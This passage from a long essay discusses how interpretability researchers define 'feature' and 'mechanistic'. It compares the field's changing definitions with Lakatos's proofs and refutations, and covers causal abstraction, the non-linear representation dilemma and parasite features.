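They also found ten features for the character count in a dictionary of 10 million features, which they had made with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the counts get larger. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths show where in the overlap the count lies. Together the ten features reproduce the curve quite closely.

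The extra dimensions are useful in two ways. If 150 counts lay along a single direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart or the largest would need enormous activations. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep them apart without extending as far in any one direction. It also makes it easier to compare the count with the width. Part of the network rotates one curve relative to the other so that the two match most closely when the line is nearly full, for example when the count is just below 50 and the width is 50. On a single direction, the network could only stretch or shift the numbers, which would not produce a match at the right point.

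This case suggests that there is no single right way to count features. We can describe the model as having ten features for the character count, or one feature in the form of a curve. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions. The ten features led them to the curve, but describing a calculation with so many small pieces makes it harder to understand, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve avoids this problem, but it took much more work to find and is practical mainly for quantities that researchers already know how to measure. The choice is like counting a star polyhedron's faces as either 12 stars or 60 triangles, though here neither side is trying to save a conjecture.

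Gurnee and colleagues also have good evidence that the model uses the curve. When they replaced the part of an activation that lies in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, they changed whether the model broke the line. The same intervention also changes the ten features, so this result does not make the curve a better description than the features.

Researchers have since tried using the curve to train models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes training a model to arrange its activations for the character count in an idealised helix. Its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 7.9 when the model was trained to predict the count directly and 4.6 when it was trained on line breaks. The helix therefore seems to capture something useful about the task, but much less than a model can learn from training on the task directly.

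### Starting from the parameters

All the definitions so far start from activations, which change with every input. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues for starting instead from the parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. They determine what the network does with its activations. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to write the parameters as a sum of simple components, called mechanisms, so that the network needs only a few mechanisms for any one input.

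Sharkey then defines features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". This makes mechanisms, rather than features, the basic units of a network. It answers the objection to the first definition from 2022, since "cat plus car" would count as a feature only if the network had a mechanism for it. It also helps with cases like the variable that counts repetitions, because we can describe what a mechanism does without first finding something in the input for it to represent.

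Sharkey describes the history of the field using Thomas Kuhn's idea of scientific paradigms rather than Lakatos's model. On this account, polysemantic neurons caused a first crisis, which superposition and sparse autoencoders resolved. Problems with the autoencoders have now caused a second. Sharkey stresses that parameter decomposition is an early idea and not yet a new paradigm.

Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, objected that it is unclear what changing the starting point achieves. Shai took Sharkey's paragraph about the new definition, replaced "parameter" with "activation", defined mechanisms as circuits of activations, and found that the paragraph read just as well. Sharkey replied that the two approaches naturally resemble each other, because parameter decomposition is meant to solve the problems of the older approach. But Sharkey said that parameter decomposition will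 probably make words such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

Shai's objection is strong. The new definition is only as clear as the idea of a mechanism, and the question Leask and colleagues asked about autoencoder units also applies to mechanisms. If two equally good decompositions of the same parameters give different mechanisms, they will also give different features. A formal definition of "mechanism" helps researchers investigate whether this happens, but does not rule it out.

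### Inside the network or in the world

Part of the confusion comes from using "feature" for both properties of the input and parts of the network. The philosopher Iwan Williams gives examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers. An influential 2020 paper said that weights connect features to one another, which makes sense only if features are inside the network, but it also described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are in the picture. Elhage and colleagues usually meant properties of the input, such as the colour red, but they also called curve detectors a feature, although these are parts of a network.

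Philosophers commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a neural network, the vehicle may be a neuron, a direction or a curve, and the content may be dogs or the number of characters in a line.

The distinction between vehicles and contents clears up several disputes about features. The third definition from 2022 picks out contents by their vehicles, since it counts a property as a feature if a large network would have a neuron for it. Leask and colleagues separate latents, which are a kind of vehicle, from features, which are contents. In the best example, the days of the week, Engels and colleagues found that the vehicle is a circle, and Gupta and colleagues found that the content has only seven values. Both can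 be right, because the shape of a vehicle does not have to match the structure of its content, although it was natural to suppose from the circle that the content was continuous too.

We can agree that the number of characters is the content and still disagree about whether its vehicle is one curve or ten directions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that such questions have a single right answer. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct division. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what the network does, which may depend on the task. This view fits character counting well. It is harder to accept for the days of the week, because the model does not treat the gaps between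 days as times of day, even though one could describe them that way.

In 2026, researchers still use "feature", but often choose more specific words. Gupta and colleagues mostly write about the "concepts" a model represents and the "directions" or "manifolds" (curves, surfaces and similar shapes in any number of dimensions) that represent them. They use "feature" mainly for the search methods, as in "feature discovery". Their summary of recent research includes circles that represent months, helices that represent numbers and structured representations of places. It also includes a warning that a model may represent something in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

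## How far the comparison with interpretability holds

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues cited Lakatos as a reason to keep revising the definition of "feature", but did not claim that interpretability works like the Teacher's class. Revision can make a definition worse as easily as better, and the class had advantages that helped its definitions improve. The comparison can give us much confidence in interpretability's changing definitions only if three premises are true.

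1. Interpretability researchers make claims that a counterexample could refute.
2. They have something that does the work of a proof, so that a counterexample can show which assumption failed.
3. The definitions they arrive at correspond to something real in neural networks.

### Claims that can fail

In 2020 there was good reason to doubt that the field made refutable claims. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. One of their examples was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't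 use the network. People find edges informative, so the maps seemed to make sense whether or not they explained the network's answer.

Morcos and Leavitt showed how to sharpen a claim about neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves.

| Version | Claim | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | Nobody can say what would count against it |
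| Weak | If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons | A network may contain them without needing them |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | It ignores features spread over many neurons |
| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity, but if the network relies on directions across many neurons, removing those should do more harm | – |

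The interpretability researchers improved the claim without a counterexample, by asking what result would count against it. Lakatos says little about this stage, because Euler's formula already made a definite prediction about any solid whose vertices, edges and faces one could count.

Many claims are now much closer to the strong version. For example, the claim that a model's circle of weekdays is continuous was definite enough for Gupta and colleagues to test and largely refute.

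Claims that something exists are harder to refute than claims about every case. Euler's conjecture is about all polyhedra, so one counterexample, such as a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame, refutes it. Interpretability researchers more often claim that a network contains some direction with a certain effect. A failed search does not refute this, because a better search might find the direction. Researchers can always try a more flexible method, but then they risk finding whatever they look for.

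### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the nearest thing to a proof in interpretability. It maps a network's inner states to the steps of a simpler algorithm and checks that the two behave alike. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second, and answers yes if the two results agree.

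A network might get the right answers in some other way. We can test this by copying part of its internal state from one run into another.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: circle, circle; star, square | Match | No match | No |
| 2: star, circle; square, square | No match | Match | No |
| Run 1 with the first result copied from run 2 | No match | No match | Yes |

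If some part of the network holds the first result, then copying that part's activations from run 2 into run 1 should change the answer in run 1 to yes. Both original answers were no, so copying an answer alone can't produce a yes.

Write N for the network, A for the algorithm and i for a change we make inside the network. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω translate changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every permitted change i,

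τ(Run(N[i])) = Run(A[ω(i)]).

We get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and make it in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small, hand-built network in which two neurons hold the result for each pair. Trained networks are rarely organized this simply. When Geiger and others trained one on this task, they could not find the algorithm's steps in separate groups of neurons. They found them only after rotating the axes of a layer so that each new axis mixed several neurons. We therefore have to decide which translations to allow, and Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations.

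Causal abstraction is partly like a proof, because both divide a claim into smaller claims that can fail separately. Cauchy broke a claim about solids into claims about stretching and triangles, and causal abstraction breaks a claim about a network's behaviour into claims about intermediate steps. When one of these fails, we know where to look. But a test covers only the pairs of runs that researchers try. They also usually train the translation between the network and the algorithm to make the two agree as often as possible, whereas Cauchy did not adjust his rubber sheet to make the total come out at 2. Agreement also does not fully show what the parts do. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To locate the variables, we also need to assign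 each one its own part of the network.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow every reversible translation, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then abstracts any network, given five assumptions:

- We could in principle list all the possible inputs, as we can with texts.
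- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns changes that copy values from runs on real inputs, as in the example with pairs. Since no two inputs share a state, each state identifies its input. Copying part of one run into another usually creates a combination that no input would produce, so we can choose which network state it translates into. We choose one that gives the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that there is one. The translation is then little more than a list of the right answers.

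Sutter and colleagues found in experiments that an algorithm could match a network even when the network could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough translation, this algorithm perfectly matched language models whose parameters were still random.

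Such a match gives us no information about how the model works. Kappa used wide readings of words to refute every statement, but a wide reading of "implements" confirms every statement. This reading resembles Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron as anything that satisfies Euler's formula, because both guarantee the answer we want.

Researchers had mostly avoided this problem by using linear translations, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction did not require them. The assumption of linearity is very like a hidden lemma. Cauchy did not state that his solids could be stretched flat, because all the solids he had in mind could be. Interpretability researchers often left linearity unstated because they always assumed it in their methods. The theorem shows how much depended on that assumption. The obvious repair is to make it part of the definition, so that an algorithm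 abstracts a network only relative to a named family of translations.

As with lemma-incorporation, the repair excludes some good cases. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that represent each symbol by a direction and its position in the sequence by a size. A linear translation cannot separate the two properly. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but we can't assume there are none. The dilemma in the paper's title is that we may miss something real if we allow only linear translations, but can find anything if we allow all of them.

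The choice of translation also affects where researchers think a step takes place. In a small network trained on the task with pairs, linear translations made the two intermediate results much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With non-linear translations, this difference disappeared.

Sutter and colleagues found some evidence in favour of linear translations. A Pythia language model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task with names only after about 3,000 training steps. A complicated translation matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, while the success of linear translations rose roughly in line with the model's success at the task. This makes the linear results look more informative, but the researchers admit that they cannot formally justify this intuition.

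### A feature the model does not use

Requiring linear translations is not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample that needs no experiment. Imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. In one layer, a single direction controls this, and the model chooses a plural verb if the activation along it is above 0. Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no connection to anything later in the network, so the model must behave exactly as it did before.

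Rotating the axes by 45° gives a new axis that mixes the useless neuron with the direction for number. Suppose "The man next to the counter" has the values −1 for gender and −0.5 for number, while "The woman next to the counter" has +1 and −0.5. We copy the second sentence's value on the new axis into the first. The first sentence then has 0 for gender and +0.5 for number, so the model continues it with "are". We built the model without a rule that women take plural verbs, but this result makes it look as if it has one.

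Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear translation can create such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another steers the output, and the states in each group are close enough together relative to their distance from the point where the output changes. They prove a similar result for rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

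They then found parasites in real models. One was a rule that women take plural verbs, which nobody would believe. Another had seemed plausible, and a standard benchmark included it as a hypothesis that models might have a step for carrying the one in addition. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 does not, so if a model has this step, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The step could not be found in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but it was found with a slightly more flexible linear translation.

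Sutter and colleagues give good reasons to think the model does not add in this way. Removing the two dimensions that the translation used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. They could also use the same difference between sums to shift the answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying. They note that models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence but not proof.

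Sutter and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. A feature is a step in an algorithm, with an input side that sets its value and an output side that affects the answer. A network must pass the copying test to have the feature, but passing is not sufficient. The two sides must also belong together in the network's own computation, a condition they have not yet defined formally. This carries some risk of monster-barring, since we reject the rule about women and verbs partly because we know English grammar. The addition case is more convincing because the experiments give a separate reason to reject the feature.

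Another possible restriction is to allow only linear maps that never make a vector longer, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does when it defines representations. Such maps can't amplify a faint difference between inputs enough to change the output. But rotations meet this condition and can still create parasites, so the restriction would probably not be enough by itself.

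These papers follow the Teacher's method more closely than anything in the 2022 paper that cited Lakatos. The class's first condition excluded the picture frame but not the crested cube. Similarly, requiring linear translations excluded the worst matches but not all the bad ones, as the useless neuron later showed. So the second premise is partly true, although researchers have so far learned more about the definition of "implements" this way than about which features networks have.

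### Whether there is something to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that interpretability is a natural science with formal objects. A neural network is a mathematical function, and researchers can read every number in it, repeat any experiment exactly and change any part they like. In these respects a network is more like a polyhedron than an animal. But researchers mainly want to know why a network handles new cases as it does, not to prove theorems about it, and they find out by observation and experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists cannot see directly and have to posit.

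The comparison with Lakatos seems to work better for some terms than for others. "Implements" is like "polyhedron", because a theorem or an imaginary network can show that a definition is too broad. "Feature" is more like "gene", because we can define it in many consistent ways and can only find out by experiment which definition picks out something that networks use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability has a real target, because a network that does well on new data must have learned some of the structure in its training data, and its intermediate calculations already amount to an explanation of its output. On their account, an explanation is faithful if its steps closely match the network's activations layer by layer. Producing the same output is not enough. They accept that some networks only memorise answers or rely on unreliable shortcuts, and that people may be unable to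 understand what a network has learned. They call the conjecture that people can understand it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they think interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

However, their definition of faithfulness has a gap. An explanation in words or computer code does not consist of activations, so we must translate it before we can say whether its steps match the network's. Without limits on the translation, the theorem of 2025 applies again. The explanation that is really in the network may exist, but we cannot yet use the definition to recognise it.

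Geiger and colleagues recommend looking at generalisation and prediction, which seems the most promising approach. Lakatos similarly judged research programmes by whether they predicted new facts. In the task with names, complicated translations worked on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, but failed on names that had not appeared in training. A translation that had found how the model keeps track of people should work whatever their names are. The test has to include new kinds of cases, since a translation can learn to handle more examples of the same kind without revealing much about the model.

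The evidence is better for some features than for others. Models seem to have a feature for whether a subject is singular or plural. When Sutter and colleagues mapped the effects of changing a model's state, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs, and those with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs. In the parasite cases, however, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. So the third premise is true of at least some features, but researchers have to establish it case by case.

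### When to define a term

Elhage and colleagues worried about settling on a definition too early, and the history of class selectivity suggests they were right. Class selectivity measures how much a neuron's response varies between classes of input, such as cats and cars. It is easy to calculate and attracted a lot of research. Morcos and Leavitt then trained networks to have less of it and found that this mostly did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it, so researchers had precisely defined something that was probably not very important.

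But the same example supports defining terms early. Morcos and Leavitt could train networks to have less class selectivity only because they had defined it exactly. Nobody could have used the same experiment to test the claim that selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network.

The history of science also offers reasons on both sides. Votsis, in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, values precise mathematical concepts because they expose claims to refutation. But new concepts usually include some cases they shouldn't and leave out others that belong, so scientists should try out wider and narrower versions. They may also need to split a concept, as Galileo did when he distinguished average from instantaneous speed, or merge two, as he did with Aristotle's "natural" and "violent" motion. Even a concept of something that does not exist can be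 useful. Physicists who wrongly thought heat was a substance called caloric still correctly held that adding heat to a body raises its internal pressure and makes it expand.

Votsis also compares scientific concepts with the features of neural networks, and suggests that features cannot be empty, as "caloric" was, because they are measurable by definition. This is reasonable for features in Votsis's sense, which are variables in a model or its data. But it is false of features in the interpretability sense, because we can measure a parasite feature very accurately even though the model has no such feature. Votsis explains the term, but a reader who knew only the interpretability sense could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

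Interpretability researchers have similar trouble among themselves. Williams and colleagues point out that separating the two meanings of "feature", as a property of the input and as a part of the network, also separates two research questions. One is whether a model represents, say, the properties of its user, and the other is which part of the model does so. Someone who treats these as one question can unknowingly protect a claim from refutation by switching to one meaning when the evidence contradicts the other.

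Researchers had a similar dispute over the word "illusion". Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues applied it to interventions that work through a direction that normally has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such results can be a natural consequence of how a network arranges its representations, so we can learn something true about the network from them. The two groups disagreed partly about networks and partly about what should count as an illusion.

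Lakatos's dialogue is sometimes a poor guide here because people remember only that the definitions changed. Williams and colleagues include Lakatos among the philosophers whom interpretability researchers cite in an often "selective or incomplete" way. In the dialogue, Gamma defines "polyhedron" as soon as the first counterexample appears, and each later definition gives the class something specific to attack. Interpretability researchers could likewise define "feature" for each claim they make and say when they change the definition. This would avoid most of the confusion without committing the field to a final definition.

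### The word "mechanistic"

"Mechanistic interpretability", the main name for this kind of research, has changed meaning in a way that does not fit Lakatos's account. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four senses of the term.

| Sense | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains networks through their causal mechanisms |
| Broad technical | Any research on the inside of a network |
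| Narrow cultural | Research by members of one particular community |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI, especially language models |

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits, groups of connected neurons that do a job together, from saliency maps. Olah was then working on vision models, where this approach was new. In 2021 Olah's group turned to language models, which other researchers had been looking inside since about 2016. Those researchers had also held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. Many people who followed Olah's work came from outside the field, often because they were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. They wrote mainly on blogs and forums that the older community did not read, and sometimes rediscovered its results.

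The two communities soon used such similar methods that "mechanistic" mostly indicated who had done the research. One popular guide counted activation patching (copying activations between runs) as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique. Later the older community began to use the word too, partly because it interested students and funders.

Some of this drift was reasonable, because researchers have to look inside a network before they can find its mechanisms, so it was natural to extend the term to any such work. But researchers who called their work mechanistic also returned to methods related to saliency maps, which Olah had introduced the word to exclude. Nobody treated this as a counterexample, and it did not lead those researchers to re-examine the word's meaning. An explanation like Bloor's, based on how communities are organised, fits these events better than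 one based on proofs and refutations.

The comparison fails here only in a limited way, because "mechanistic" names a field and no important conjecture depends on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe make a similar distinction. They think researchers can usually settle disputes over words such as "feature" by discussing them in shared venues, whereas "mechanistic" also marks membership of a group.

Several people have tried to give the word a definite meaning again. Some reserve it for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output, but this excludes most of the early work that made the term popular. Williams and colleagues take their definition from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so as to produce something. Their definition includes older work with the same aim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that the explanation be falsifiable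 and be about the model itself. Readers could infer from either definition what kind of evidence to expect, which they cannot do from the cultural senses. Both definitions are closer to Carnap's explication than to anything in Lakatos's dialogue, because neither depends on a proof.
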